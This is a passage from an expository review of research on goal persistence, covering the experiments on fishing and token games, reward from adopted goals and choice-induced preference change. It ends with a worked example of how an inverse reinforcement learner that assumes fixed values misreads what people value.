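If the effect is real, it can't be the kind of filtering in which people fail to notice the better option, because they could see what each option required and were explicitly invited to switch. People could still have declined to think about it, which is how Chu and Schulz interpret the result. They propose that a goal is rewarding as soon as a person has it, because it settles what to do and think about next, so people don't reconsider unless the goal loses its point or becomes very demanding. This reward differs slightly from a goal bonus because it comes from having a goal, not from progress or success.

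The stories involved helping animals and children in trouble, and it can feel unkind to abandon a lost kitten just to save 15 clicks. Chu and Schulz acknowledge that this may have made people unusually likely to stick with their original goal. Lena has no obligation to run the marathon, so her case is closer to the restaurants.

### Deliberation, implementation and goal shielding

The best-known account of how choosing a goal changes a person's thinking is the Rubicon model, developed by the psychologists Heinz Heckhausen and Peter Gollwitzer. It is named after the river that Julius Caesar crossed with his army in 49 BC, after which he could not turn back. In the deliberation phase, people compare possible goals by how attractive and achievable each one is. Once they have chosen, they enter the implementation phase, where they stop comparing and work out how to reach the goal. In this model,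 Lena moved from deliberation to implementation when she entered the race.

Psychologists have tried to measure something like the philosophers' idea that intentions resist reconsideration. Cheng and colleagues describe a study by Gollwitzer and Brandstätter in which people listed, in early December, projects they wanted to finish over Christmas. Those told to plan in more detail were more likely to have finished when the researchers checked later. This shows that planning helps people carry out their goals, but not that they had stopped weighing alternatives.

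Studies of goal shielding come closer. Shielding means that having one goal in mind makes competing goals harder to think of. *The adaptive value of stubborn goals* (Holton, Niv and O'Reilly, 2025) describes an experiment in which reminding people of a goal such as studying made them slower to recognise a word for a related temptation, such as "basketball". (Holton here is the psychologist Eleanor Holton, not the philosopher Richard Holton.) *The Compass of Commitment* applies a similar idea to joint projects, where a sense of commitment may protect people from distractions when others are relying on them. Shielding is a form of filtering, since basketball can come to mind less readily without becoming less fun. However, recognising a word slightly more slowly is weak evidence that shielding would lead someone to turn down a year of free lessons.

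A strict Rubicon model also doesn't easily explain why people give up. If they stopped evaluating a goal after choosing it, they would carry on however badly it went. Holton, Niv and O'Reilly suggest that people keep monitoring their chosen goal, perhaps by comparing their progress with a usual rate, without continually checking every alternative. Foraging animals seem to do something similar when they leave a patch once it yields less than the average for the area. Lena would then reconsider if her training went badly, but might not if the cello offer got better.

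### Fishing for one kind of seafood

Holton, Grohn and colleagues tested this difference directly in *Goal commitment is supported by vmPFC through selective attention* (2024). In their game, 30 people filled fishing nets with crab, octopus or fish. Each turn, the screen showed how much of each they could take. A net could hold only one kind, so anyone who switched had to empty it and start again. A full net earned 25p and a partly full one earned nothing.

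Suppose a player has 10 crabs in a net that holds 30. If the player keeps adding 5 a turn, filling the net will take four more turns. If octopus is available at 10 a turn, the player could throw the crabs back and fill the net in three. In the actual game, the offers drifted from turn to turn and sometimes jumped, so the researchers compared people with a computer model that simulated many possible futures and chose whichever kind should fill the net soonest.

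People mostly behaved like the model, but they stayed with their catch too long. Holton and colleagues measured each person's persistence bias as how much better switching had to be, by the model's estimate, for that person to be equally likely to switch or stay. The bias grew as the net filled.

Players' growing reluctance to switch looks like a sunk-cost effect, because a player with a nearly full net would give up more crabs by switching. The model already accounted for the turns those crabs would save, so their real value doesn't explain the extra reluctance. This possible sunk-cost effect makes the experiment harder to interpret than the ones with restaurants and kittens.

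The researchers also distinguished temptation, when another kind of seafood became more plentiful, from frustration, when the player's own kind became scarce. As the net filled, both had less influence on whether people switched, but the influence of temptation faded faster. Neither sunk costs nor a goal bonus predicts this difference, because reluctance to waste 10 crabs, or to give up the bonus, should count equally against switching in both cases. Filtering does predict it, because a player watching the crabs will notice when they become scarce but may not notice that octopus have become more plentiful. This is the clearest evidence for filtering in any of these experiments.

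A separate task provided more direct evidence about attention. Between decisions, crab, octopus and fish symbols flashed for half a second, and people had to click where each had been. They knew their answers would not affect the offers. They were faster and more accurate with the symbol for the item they were collecting, and their accuracy for that symbol improved the longer they collected the item, while their accuracy for the other symbols did not change. People with a larger advantage for the symbol of the item they were collecting tended to have a larger persistence bias (correlation 0.50).

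The correlation doesn't show that attention caused the persistence. People tend to look at what they want, so a goal bonus could have made the crabs both more attractive and easier to spot. Holton and colleagues acknowledge that their task can't fully separate attention that people direct towards a goal from attention that a rewarding object attracts. They lean towards goal-directed attention because people's attention moved quickly to the new symbol when they switched goals.

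The participants made their first 300 choices in a brain scanner. Activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC), an area low in the middle of the front of the brain, rose as a net filled and tracked progress even between decisions. People with a stronger signal there had a larger persistence bias and attention advantage. In the ventral striatum, an area that responds to reward, the signal for the value of the alternatives faded as people approached their goal, but the signal for the value of their own goal did not.

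The team then recruited 26 people with brain damage and analysed the results of 23. Only damage in the vmPFC predicted less persistence. The five patients with damage there filled their nets faster than the other patients, and about as fast as healthy people of the same age. They seem to have given up on bad goals at better moments, since their choices were no more random. Five patients is a small number, but the region largely matched the one found in the scans. The result does not settle whether the damage weakened a filter or removed a bonus, because the vmPFC helps to represent both how much options are worth and which information matters.

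Other researchers have found the same bias in people and compared it with that of language models. In a goal commitment task in *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026), people had an average persistence score of 3.17, compared with 4.55 for GPT-5 and 2.49 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Claude Sonnet 4.5 switched goals in only 10 of its 40 runs, too few to give it a score. Centaur, a model trained to predict people's choices in psychology experiments, scored −1.68. It abandoned goals even when keeping them was better, and completed about 20, compared with 39 for people. So a system that learns from many human choices won't necessarily learn to persist as people do.

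### Why stubborn goals can be useful

Persistence lowers people's scores in these games, but it might help them elsewhere. Holton, Niv and O'Reilly propose three functions for it, using the example of someone who decides in the morning to make lasagne for dinner.

A settled goal leaves a person with less to think about, as Bratman argued about plans. The cook can look for pasta sheets in the supermarket and ignore everything else. Changing goals also takes mental effort, because the person has to see the situation differently. Molinaro, Lidayan and Collins (2025), in *Investigating the Role of Representation Switching Costs in Goal Persistence Bias*, tested this with 67 people who chose between competing goals, some of which shared the same rule for choosing actions. People persisted too long overall, and when they switched, they preferred goals with the same rule. This preference was stronger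 in people who slowed down more when the rule changed. These preliminary results suggest that some persistence comes from the effort of switching rather than the appeal of the goal.

Saving effort can't be the whole explanation, because people can be very flexible about how they pursue a goal while remaining rigid about the goal itself (Holton, Niv and O'Reilly). If the shop has no pasta sheets, a cook who planned to make lasagne may drive across town for some, even though making a curry would be easier.

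A settled goal can also protect people from temptation. People often prefer a larger, later reward while both rewards are far off, then reverse that preference when the smaller one is close. The cook may know in the morning that a home-made dinner is the better choice, but want a takeaway when walking past the restaurant at seven. If having a settled goal keeps the cook from noticing the restaurant, this reversal is less likely. Like resolutions, this explains why people keep a goal on a wet Tuesday better than it explains why they keep it after the neighbour's offer.

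Both of these functions mainly involve filtering, but the other proposed function, supplying motivation, involves a bonus. Children will spend half an hour building a tower of blocks, get upset if anyone interferes, and knock it over as soon as they finish. They seem to want to complete the tower although they have no use for it. Holton, Niv and O'Reilly borrow the philosopher Henry Sidgwick's observation that adults may take up a sport for the exercise or the company, but want to win once a game starts. Players would find it hard to decide where to kick a ball by asking what is best for their health and friendships, and the score gives them something simpler to aim at.

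Lena's race could work the same way. If she started running to stay healthy, a training plan lets her decide how far to run on Sunday, which she couldn't work out from the goal of being healthy alone. The risk is that she will keep following the plan after it stops being good for her health, for instance by running a marathon on an injured knee.

The review is more convincing about what functions persistence could serve than about which one explains a given case. The three functions predict different patterns. If people persist to save thought, they should do so more when there are many alternatives or when finding out about them takes a lot of time or effort. If they persist to guard against interference, they should do so more when they expect temptation. If goals supply motivation, people should be most attached to goals with abstract or distant benefits, such as climbing a mountain, and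 less attached to goals such as getting lunch when they are hungry. Holton, Niv and O'Reilly leave these predictions for future research.

### Progress as a source of value

*Building momentum* (Aenugu and O'Doherty, 2025) used a game in which players who switched goals could keep what they had collected, unlike in the fishing game, where they lost their catch. Players collected three kinds of token: cats, hats and cars. Seven tokens of one kind made a suit worth 10 points, and an incomplete suit was worth nothing. Each round, a player tried for one kind of token. For 30 rounds, one kind might have an 80% chance of success and the others 20%. Then the odds changed, and a different kind became the easiest to collect.

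Aenugu and O'Doherty propose that people value a goal by its momentum, in analogy with physics, where momentum is mass times velocity:

$$\text{momentum} = \text{share of the goal completed} \times \text{current rate of progress}$$

Suppose a player has five hats and one cat when the chance of getting a hat drops to 20% and the chance of getting a cat rises to 80%. The two missing hats will take 10 rounds on average, and the six missing cats will take only 7.5. But the hats have a momentum of about 0.14 (5/7 × 0.2) and the cats about 0.11 (1/7 × 0.8), so a player who goes by momentum will stick with the hats. In the full model, players are even slower to switch because they learn the rate of progress gradually, so for a while they overestimate how fast the hats are coming.

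In the first two experiments, with 44 and 49 people, the suit with the most tokens often didn't have the best odds, and when it didn't, players still chose it more often than the suit that did. This can be sensible if a suit is nearly complete, so Aenugu and O'Doherty also built a simulated player that estimated how long each suit would take and favoured the quickest. People chose the suit with the most tokens more often than the simulated player did, and they completed fewer suits. In a third experiment, 67 people learned the odds at the start of each block of rounds, but not which suit had the best odds. They did better, but still fell short of the simulated player.

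Sunk costs should matter less in this game, because players could leave a suit without losing anything. They also often went back to an advanced suit after leaving it. Reluctance to switch could explain why players stayed with a suit, but not why they returned to one. Filtering doesn't explain the returns well, since a player who had stopped considering a suit would have no reason to go back to it. Players seem to have remained somewhat attracted to the suit itself.

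Players might still have been planning ahead badly. A fourth experiment, with 39 people, tested this by making the suits different sizes. A player with two of four cats and a player with six of eight cars both need two more tokens, but the cars are 75% complete and the cats only 50%. The momentum model predicted people's choices better than the planning models did, which suggests that people care about the fraction they have completed as well as the work that remains. People varied in how much they did this. In the first experiment, the momentum model described 72% of players better than a rival model in which players look for the best odds and stick with them. Among players who knew the odds, the share fell to 58%.

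Choosing a goal by momentum takes less calculation than planning ahead. In simulations, it worked nearly as well when the odds changed gradually, but did worse when they changed suddenly. The neighbour's offer is a sudden change. By April, Lena has done three of her nine months of training and is making steady progress, while the cello has no momentum, however good the offer is.

Momentum can't explain the restaurant or kitten results, where people had made no more progress towards the goal they kept than towards the one they refused. It also isn't quite the same as a goal bonus, because its formula gives value to any suit with tokens in it, whether or not the player has adopted that suit as a goal. The two are hard to separate in this game because players make progress on a suit only by choosing to collect it.

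An experiment could separate these explanations by giving players a suit that someone else has mostly filled. If players favour it as much as one they filled themselves, they are attracted to the nearly finished task, and having chosen the goal adds little. If they favour only the suit they chose, even when both suits hold the same number of tokens, that would be better evidence for a goal bonus than any of these experiments has provided.

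## How adopted goals become rewarding, and whether the reward lasts

In the fishing and token games, whatever people kept collecting also earned them money or points, so it is hard to tell how much of its appeal came from the goal. Molinaro and Collins (2026), in *Reward function compression facilitates goal-dependent reinforcement learning*, ran experiments with goals that are worth nothing in themselves, where this should be easier to tell.

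### Learning from a meaningless pattern

In their online task, people see a picture and have 1.5 seconds to press one of three keys. Each picture has one right key, which people find by trial and error. Each block contains six pictures, shown 12 times each. In some blocks, a right answer brings up "+1" and a wrong answer "+0". In the others, each trial starts with two abstract patterns, one labelled "Goal" and the other "Nongoal", and a right answer then brings up the goal pattern without its label. People also press a separate key to collect each +1 or goal pattern, which shows whether they have recognised it.

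People can learn from the patterns, but usually less well than from points. *Human hacks and bugs in the recruitment of reward systems for goal achievement*, by Molinaro and Collins, reports this result from an earlier version of the task, in which guessing would be right 33% of the time. When the goal pattern changed on every trial, 90 people chose the right key 65% of the time, compared with 79% when they were learning from points. When the goal pattern stayed the same throughout, another 93 people chose correctly 76% of the time, compared with 79% for points.

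The first of the 2026 experiments, with 54 people, used between one and four pairs of patterns in a block. People did worse as the number of goal patterns increased, and even with only one they did worse than with points. This is a little odd, because the screen showed the current goal at the start of each trial, so nobody needed to remember the others. Molinaro and Collins infer that people kept the whole set in mind and tried to work out what the goals had in common.

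But people might have confused the patterns more when there were more of them, so a second experiment, with 51 people, used eight shapes in every goal block, four of them goals. In the easy blocks, a single feature identified the goals, such as being filled in. In the hard blocks, people had to check shape, colour and filling every time. The goals might be a filled orange diamond, a filled green circle, an empty green diamond and an empty orange circle. People learned the right keys better in the easy blocks, by around 8 percentage points, although each goal appeared equally often in both. They also recognised the goals more reliably in the easy blocks, but controlling for failures to recognise them didn't remove the difference in learning.

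Molinaro and Collins explain these results with two kinds of memory. At first, people hold the goal in working memory, which has room for only a few things, and compare each result with it. That leaves less room for remembering which key goes with which picture. If the goals have something simple in common, people can replace them with a rule, such as "filled shapes are good". With practice, the rule moves into long-term memory, and people can then recognise a good result with little effort. Molinaro and Collins call this reward function compression.

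Lena could do something similar with her four-hour target. Her target pace is about 5 minutes 41 seconds per kilometre, so she could treat any faster kilometre as a good one. After a few weeks, seeing 5:38 on her watch might please her before she thought about the race in October.

The evidence is better for the rule than for its move into long-term memory. When the same shapes came back in later blocks, people collected the goals faster, in 316 milliseconds on average instead of 422, and the improvement was greater in the easy blocks. People also tended to learn better in whichever kind of block they collected goals faster. Molinaro and Collins acknowledge that the cause could run the other way, because someone who has learned the right keys expects to see a goal and is ready to collect it. Repetition alone doesn't seem to be enough, since in another experiment, showing each goal more often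 didn't help when there were too many goals to hold in mind.

### Whether the pattern is rewarding or only informative

Someone could learn the right keys in this task without finding the goal pattern rewarding at all. The pattern means "correct", and a person who wants to do well can use that information in the same way as a tick from a teacher. The computational models of the task can't rule this out, because they assume that the pattern is a reward. In these models, a person updates the value $Q$ of pressing a key for a particular picture after each result:

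$$Q_{\text{new}} = Q + \alpha\,(r - Q)$$

Here $r$ is the reward the person has just received, and $\alpha$, the learning rate, sets how far one result moves their expectation. People could learn less well from goals because $\alpha$ is lower, so they reach the same expectation more slowly, or because $r$ is smaller, so their expectation levels off at a lower value. In the earlier study, a lower learning rate fitted the data best when the goal changed on every trial. When the goal stayed the same, a smaller reward fitted best, with a goal pattern worth 0.94 of a point on average.

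People's own reports are better evidence that the pattern was rewarding. On a scale from 1 to 5, people with a constant goal pattern rated getting it at 3.41 for how rewarding it felt, not far below the 3.60 they gave to points. Before the instructions, they liked the future goal and nongoal patterns about equally, but at the end of the session they rated the goal pattern 0.65 of a point higher. Some of that liking could come from familiarity, because the goal pattern appeared after every right answer and people were right about three-quarters of the time. Molinaro and Collins did not follow up after the session, so the preference may have faded by the next day.

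Brain scans provide some support too. In an experiment by McDougle and colleagues (2022), on which Molinaro and Collins based their task, goal patterns and points produced similar learning signals in brain areas that respond to reward. However, one such area, the dorsomedial striatum, showed no statistically significant signal for goals.

Activity in reward areas can be misleading, though. In *Goal congruency dominates reward value in accounting for behavioral and neural correlates* (Frömer, Dean Wolf and Shenhav, 2019), two groups of 30 people rated consumer products and then saw them in sets of four. In some blocks they picked the product they liked most, and in others the one they liked least. One group did this in a brain scanner.

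Earlier studies had found that people choose faster when all the options are attractive, and researchers had generally attributed this to the attraction of reward. Frömer and colleagues found the same effect when people were asked to choose the best product, but when asked to choose the worst, people were slower with attractive sets and faster with unattractive ones. Brain scans showed that activity in the ventral striatum and the vmPFC, two areas that researchers often treat as the brain's valuation system, rose with how much better the chosen product fitted the instruction than the others did, even when the best fit was the product the person liked least.

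The same areas also tracked the overall attractiveness of the set, whichever instruction people were following. People's ratings of how much they liked a whole set depended on how attractive the products were, not on how well they fitted the instruction. The goal seems to have changed which product people were looking for, but not how much they liked any of them. So a strong signal in these areas doesn't show that someone values what they have chosen.

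This goal was brief, and participants had no reason to care about finding the worst product. Lena's marathon may well have affected her more deeply. Still, the experiment shows that a goal can control what people look for, and even how quickly they choose, without changing their likes and dislikes.

### When reaching a goal counts for more than the prize

Most real goals bring something that people would want anyway, and reaching the goal may add to it. Molinaro and Collins (2023), in *Intrinsic rewards explain context-sensitive valuation in reinforcement learning*, combine the two in one formula:

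$$\text{experienced reward} = \omega \times \text{goal signal} + (1-\omega) \times \text{outcome}$$

The goal signal is 1 if the person got the best result available and 0 if they didn't. The weight $\omega$ sets how much this signal matters compared with the outcome itself. In the paper's example, someone happily orders chocolate ice cream and then notices that the cart also has pistachio, which they like more. The chocolate tastes the same, but they didn't get the best ice cream available.

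The model can explain a strange mistake that people made in other researchers' experiments, which had 800 participants. Participants learned about pairs of options by trying them. In one pair, each option gave either 10 points or nothing, and the better option gave points 75% of the time and the worse one 25%. Another pair had the same odds but gave 1 point instead of 10. People then chose between the worse 10-point option and the better 1-point option. The 10-point option was worth more on average (2.5 points against 0.75), but people chose it only 42% of the time.

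The average estimate of $\omega$ was 0.56. To simplify, suppose a payout always counts as reaching the goal and 10 points count as an outcome of 1. The option that pays 10 points a quarter of the time has an average experienced reward of 0.25. The option that pays 1 point three-quarters of the time gets 0.56 × 0.75 from the goal signal and 0.44 × 0.075 from the points, or about 0.45 in total. The second option feels better because it reaches the goal more often, although it earns fewer points on average.

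Range adaptation is a rival explanation that doesn't involve goals. On this account, people judge each outcome by where it falls between the worst and the best on offer, so 1 point out of a possible 1 feels as good as 10 out of 10. This predicts much the same mistake. The goal model best described about 34% of the participants and range adaptation 19%, while other models best described the rest. The goal model also did better in a new preregistered experiment and its replication. But Molinaro and Collins infer from people's choices that they had the goal of getting the best available result, and some participants may have had no such goal.

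If the goal model is right, part of a goal's reward can last after the goal ends. In the final test, people no longer saw the original pairs or had the goal of picking the better option in each. They still chose as if the options had kept the value they gained while that goal applied.

In Lena's case, an effect like this could look like a change in standing values. Suppose a Thursday run is worth 10 to her, plus another 4 because of the marathon, and she has learned to expect 14. After October, each run gives her only 10. With a learning rate of 0.2, the formula above puts her expectation at 13.2 after one run, 11.3 after five and 10.4 after ten. For several weeks she would be keener to run than she was in January, but only because her expectations were out of date. If she stopped running right after the race, no new runs would correct those expectations, and she might keep remembering Thursday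 evenings as better than they would be now.

### How choosing affects liking

Lena might also have started to prefer running as soon as she chose it in January. Psychologists have looked for such an effect since 1956, when Jack Brehm introduced the free-choice paradigm. People rate a set of items, choose between two that they rated about equally, and then rate everything again. Typically, their rating of the chosen item rises and their rating of the rejected one falls. The usual explanation is cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of having thoughts or actions that conflict. Having turned down something good is uncomfortable, so people come to think less of it.

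Chen and Risen, in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences*, argued that experiments like this could find the effect even if nobody's preferences changed. Their simplest example concerns a study of four-year-olds and capuchin monkeys. Replacing the original stickers and sweets with fruit, it goes as follows:

1. A child seems to like an apple, a banana and a cherry equally, but may have slight preferences that the first test didn't pick up.
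2. There are six possible orders of preference. If the child chooses the apple over the banana, the three that put the banana above the apple become unlikely.
3. The remaining orders are apple-banana-cherry, apple-cherry-banana and cherry-apple-banana. The cherry comes above the banana in two of the three.
4. So if the child now chooses between the banana and the cherry, we should expect the cherry about two-thirds of the time.

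Children picked the previously rejected item 37% of the time, which is close to the one-third we would expect if their preferences never changed. The result looked like evidence that rejecting the item had made them like it less because the original researchers had expected an even split if choosing had no effect.

Ratings have the same problem, because they are imprecise and choices can reveal preferences that the ratings missed. Suppose that everyone in a group has always liked one of two prints 2 points more than the other, with half the group preferring each print, but on the first day they all happen to rate the two equally. Each person then chooses the print they really prefer. If their second ratings are accurate, they will rate the chosen print 2 points higher than the rejected one, although nobody has changed their mind.

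Chen and Risen tested this with 80 students, who ranked 15 art prints and chose between the ones they had placed seventh and ninth. Half of the students chose before ranking the prints again, and half chose afterwards. The chosen and rejected prints moved apart in the second ranking even among students who had not yet chosen, so their choice could not have caused the change. According to *Cognitive Dissonance Resolution Is Related to Episodic Memory*, the change was no larger among the students who chose first.

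Chen and Risen also offered a proof that the classic design must produce the effect even when preferences are stable. Alós-Ferrer and Shi, in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, showed that the theorem is incorrect as stated, though it holds in a particular case. One weak point in the proof is that when an imprecise first rating puts one item ahead, the second rating will tend to put it less far ahead, which can cancel or even reverse the effect. The classic design can still mistake existing preferences for new ones, but it doesn't have to do so every time.

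Later studies corrected for the problem, for example by comparing people who chose before the second rating with people who chose after it. *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them* (Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman, 2021) combined 43 corrected studies, covering 2,191 participants in total. It found an average effect of 0.40 standard deviations and no evidence that unpublished negative results explained it. So choosing something does seem to make people like it somewhat more, even though much of the earlier evidence was unsound.

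Another approach prevents existing preferences from guiding the choice. *Do Decisions Shape Preference?* describes an experiment in which people rated holiday destinations before and after making a choice without knowing which destinations they were choosing between. Their ratings still changed. Lena's choice in January was quite similar, because she had no clear preference to guide her either.

The effect may depend on what people are choosing between. In *Does choice change preferences?*, Alós-Ferrer and Granic (2021) had people choose between lotteries with stated prizes and odds, and paid them according to their choices. Each participant first chose between a target lottery and one that was obviously better or worse, so the researchers could randomly assign who would choose the target and who would reject it. Participants then chose between the target and a new lottery that was neither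 clearly better nor clearly worse. In a large preregistered experiment, having chosen the target the first time made almost no difference to how often people chose it the second time.

This is good evidence that choosing something doesn't automatically make people want it more. However, one lottery in the first choice was better in every way, so choosing it required no sacrifice that could cause dissonance. Lena gave up an appealing alternative, and the value of a marathon or a cello is harder to judge than that of a lottery with a stated prize and odds. If choosing affects liking mainly when the options are close and their value is vague, her decision in January likely had that effect.

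The findings on how long the effect lasts are mixed. In older work that *When Flexibility Is Stable* reviews, one study found that changes in people's ratings of books held steady for half an hour. In another, people's ratings of jobs had not changed immediately after they chose one. The chosen job was less attractive after 4 minutes, more attractive after 15, and unchanged after 90. PsyPost's *Our preferences change to reflect the choices we make* reports a study in which people still rated their chosen holiday destinations higher three years later, but only if they had made the choice themselves rather than followed a computer's instruction. Three years is far longer than any temporary reward from a goal should last. But the original corrections don't settle how common such long effects are, and a higher rating for a holiday doesn't measure how much someone would give up to go on it.

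### When an outside aim becomes a person's own

People often adopt goals that began with someone else. The psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan, who developed self-determination theory, call this process internalisation and distinguish several degrees of it. Suppose Lena's coach tells her to stretch after every run. At first she may stretch only when he is watching. Later she may do it alone because she would feel guilty otherwise, which is called introjection. She may then come to see the point of stretching and do it for that reason, which is identification. If stretching also fits with the other things she cares about, such as staying active into old age, it is called integration.

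The theory predicts that people internalise an aim more fully when they feel that they have some choice, are competent at the activity and are close to the people who encourage it. Deci and colleagues tested part of this in 1994 with a dull computer task in which people watched for lights on a screen. The experimenters gave some participants a reason for doing the task, acknowledged that it was boring, and invited them to take part without pressing them. Participants who had more of this support were more likely to continue when later left alone and free to stop. Those who continued after receiving little support tended not to say that they enjoyed the task or found it important, so guilt seems a likelier motive than enthusiasm.

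If Lena is still running in December with no race ahead, then, that doesn't prove that she values running. She may just not want to feel like someone who gives up. In either case she would have kept running without the goal, but a doctor's order to rest for a year would probably relieve her only if she was running to avoid that feeling.

A simulation shows how a reward could outlast its source. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner (2024), in *Value Internalization*, trained an artificial agent to move around a small grid. Each step carried a small penalty, and a simulated caregiver rewarded the agent for reaching a green square. When the caregiver left after 6,000 rounds, an ordinary agent soon stopped going to the square because it was no longer rewarded for doing so. Another version had learned to predict the caregiver's rewards, and it used those predictions as a reward after the caregiver left. It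 kept reaching the square as often as an agent whose caregiver had stayed.

When trained on a twelfth of the data, the second agent learned to go round in loops that its own prediction rated highly, and it reached the square less often. A person could internalise an aim badly in a similar way, for instance by coming to believe at a running club that more kilometres are always better. The simulation shows that continuing after the outside reward has gone requires some replacement for it, and that the replacement may be a poor copy. It isn't evidence about how people internalise values, since Rong and Kleiman-Weiner built the ability to do so into the agent.

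### Habits of thought that outlive a commitment

A commitment may still affect how someone thinks after they have completely rejected it. The philosopher Sara Aronowitz imagines Masha, who grew up in a religious Jewish household and sincerely followed its laws. Masha later becomes an atheist and no longer sees any reason to keep meat and dairy apart. But when she plans lunch, she still asks herself whether to have meat or dairy. She still counts a day as starting at sunset, and she plans the Sabbath separately from the rest of the week.

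Aronowitz argues that Masha still partly values her former way of life. The argument uses a state space, which is the situations and options into which a person divides the world before choosing. Masha can end up with a different lunch if she asks herself "meat or dairy?" than if she asks "spicy or mild?", even if her tastes stay the same. A model based only on what she finds rewarding would leave out this influence on what she does.

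One reply is that a state space only reflects what someone values. An engineer building a robot to get through hedge mazes would first decide what to reward, such as a quick escape, and then choose a simple map that served that goal. The map would reflect the robot's aim without adding another. Aronowitz answers that people don't get their categories this way. They pick some up from their language and culture and keep others from earlier in life, and rebuilding them all whenever their values changed would take a lot of effort. As an example of the influence of language, French speakers in one experiment were more likely than German speakers to see a new event begin when someone in a film changed direction, which matches a difference in how the two languages describe movement.

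Aronowitz thinks Masha is ambivalent and could resolve the conflict either by changing her categories or by moving back towards her old values. Another example is Zaid, who doesn't care about birds but spends a lot of time with a brother who does. Zaid gradually picks up his brother's categories, and Aronowitz thinks this gives him some reason to start caring about birds.

The argument is more persuasive about influence than about value. Almost everyone plans by a seven-day week with a religious history, but it would be strange to say they all partly value the Sabbath. If Masha would happily eat a cheeseburger as soon as someone suggested it, her old question seems to affect which lunches come to mind more than how much she values them, which is closer to filtering. If a cheeseburger still made her slightly uneasy, it would be more natural to say she had kept some of the old value. Aronowitz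 doesn't know of any experiment testing whether people's past values survive in their state spaces, though it is plausible that they do, since memories are often slow to change.

Lena's training could leave similar traces. For two years after the race, she might spend her free Sundays choosing between a long run and an easy one, and rarely think of going to a concert instead. This could keep her running without making running any more rewarding.

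### Goals that people adopt in order to play

Games are the most familiar example of goals that people take up and then drop. In his 2020 book *Games: Agency as Art*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen distinguishes two reasons for trying to win. An achievement player wants the win itself or something that comes with it, such as a prize. A striving player takes on the goal of winning for the sake of the struggle. In a chess game, she may care intensely about taking her friend's bishop, then stop caring about it soon after the game ends.

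One of Nguyen's arguments for the existence of striving players is that people avoid some easy ways of winning. Someone who plays a board game with his wife every week might find a strategy guide that would let him beat her every time. If he mainly wanted to win, he should read it. He doesn't, because it would spoil the games, even though he will still try his best to win the next one. Nguyen also points to games like Twister, where the best part is falling over. Falling over is only funny if the players were trying to stay up, so they have to adopt a goal they ultimately hope not to reach.

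If this is right, a goal can be absorbing without changing a person's standing values. The player values a good struggle before, during and after the game, but wants the bishop only during it. A goal bonus describes this experience better than filtering alone, because a player who had only stopped thinking about other things would have no reason to be pleased about the bishop. Nguyen's cases come from reflection on play, not measurement, but they are easy to recognise, and the collapse in voting on Stack Overflow after people earned a badge fits the same pattern.

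Nguyen thinks people sometimes fail to set such goals aside. He calls it value capture when someone with rich and subtle values adopts a simplified version of them, often a number, and the simplified version takes over. For example, a person buys a step counter to get healthier and ends up caring mostly about steps. Molinaro and Collins suggest a connection with their own work, since a simple rule for recognising success saves effort, and people may keep it for that reason even when it leaves out much of what they wanted.

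Games make it easier to let go of a goal because the rules set an end, the points are no use afterwards, and the players usually do something else next. Counting steps with a step counter has no set end. Lena's marathon falls in between. It ends on a definite day in October, but in November her watch will still show her pace, and the other runners at the club will still be comparing theirs.

### What may remain after the race

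The evidence that a goal can bring a temporary reward is fairly good. Nguyen's players stop wanting the bishop when the game ends, and in the experiment by Frömer and colleagues, people could switch between looking for the best and the worst product while their liking for the products stayed the same. There is less evidence for lasting change, and most of it comes from studies of choosing rather than pursuing a goal. The corrected free-choice studies make it likely that choosing can raise liking a little, and the holiday ratings suggest that the change sometimes lasts for years. Nobody measured the liking for goal patterns after the session, so it isn't evidence of lasting change.

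To find out whether Lena's values had changed, a researcher would have to wait some months after the marathon. The day after the race, she would still expect a run to bring the extra reward it had brought during training. By the following spring, she would have had time to learn what an ordinary run was like. If she then chose a run over an equally easy evening of music because she looked forward to it, and not out of guilt or habit, it would be reasonable to say that the marathon had changed her standing values.

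## What a learner gets wrong when it assumes fixed values

A value learner mostly has to infer what people value from what they do while pursuing a goal, such as running a race, because it can rarely wait until the goal is over. If it assumes that a single fixed reward function explains all their choices, it will treat the effect of the goal as part of what they value, and it may badly mispredict what they do once the goal is gone.

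### A walk to A or B

Suppose people can walk to either of two places, A and B. Each is worth 10 to them, and every step costs 1. They start equally far from both, and half of them head for A. A gust of wind then blows the people heading for A off course, so that A is 6 steps away and B only 4. The learner sees only what happens next, which is that 70% of them carry on to A. (The 70% comes from the restaurant game that Cheng and colleagues ran, and the other numbers are invented.)

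After the gust, going to A is worth 10 − 6 = 4 and going to B is worth 10 − 4 = 6. With $\beta = 1$, the choice rule gives

$$P(A) = \frac{\exp(4)}{\exp(4) + \exp(6)} \approx 0.12$$

A learner that started with the correct rewards would therefore expect 12% of people to carry on, but 70% do. If it takes $\beta$ and the cost of a step as known, it can only explain the difference by revising its estimates of what A and B are worth.

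For the choice rule to give 70%, going to A has to be worth about 0.85 more than going to B, since ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85. A is also 2 steps farther away, so the learner concludes that A is worth about 2.85 more than B.

This estimate fits the behaviour after the gust perfectly. But if people start again, equally far from both places, the learner predicts that about 94.5% of them will choose A, when only half do.

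An assistant that relied on the estimate would make people worse off. If A were 2 steps farther than B at the start of a new trip, the assistant would send them to A, because 2.85 is more than 2, and they would walk 2 extra steps to a place they like no better than B.

*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that misjudging how noisy people are can be fairly harmless, because it only rescales their rewards. But changing $\beta$ wouldn't fix the learner's mistake about A. With $\beta = 0.5$, the learner would predict that 86% of people choose A from a fresh start, and with $\beta = 2$, 99%.

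Seeing some fresh starts too would help, mainly by showing that the learner's model doesn't fit. With equal numbers of fresh starts and choices after the gust, and $\beta = 1$, the best-fitting gap between A and B is about 1.5. The learner then predicts that 82% of people will choose A from a fresh start and 38% will carry on after the gust, but the true figures are 50% and 70%. No gap can fit both figures, because the gust makes A less attractive, so the model always predicts that fewer people will choose A after the gust, when in fact more do.

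*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) separates two problems: several reward functions may fit the same behaviour, or the learner's model of how people choose may be wrong. The learner watching the walkers has a wrong model. It arrives at one clear answer, 2.85, and nothing that people do after the gust suggests a mistake. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that, in general, a wrong model of choice still produces a well-defined reward function, which need not be the person's own.

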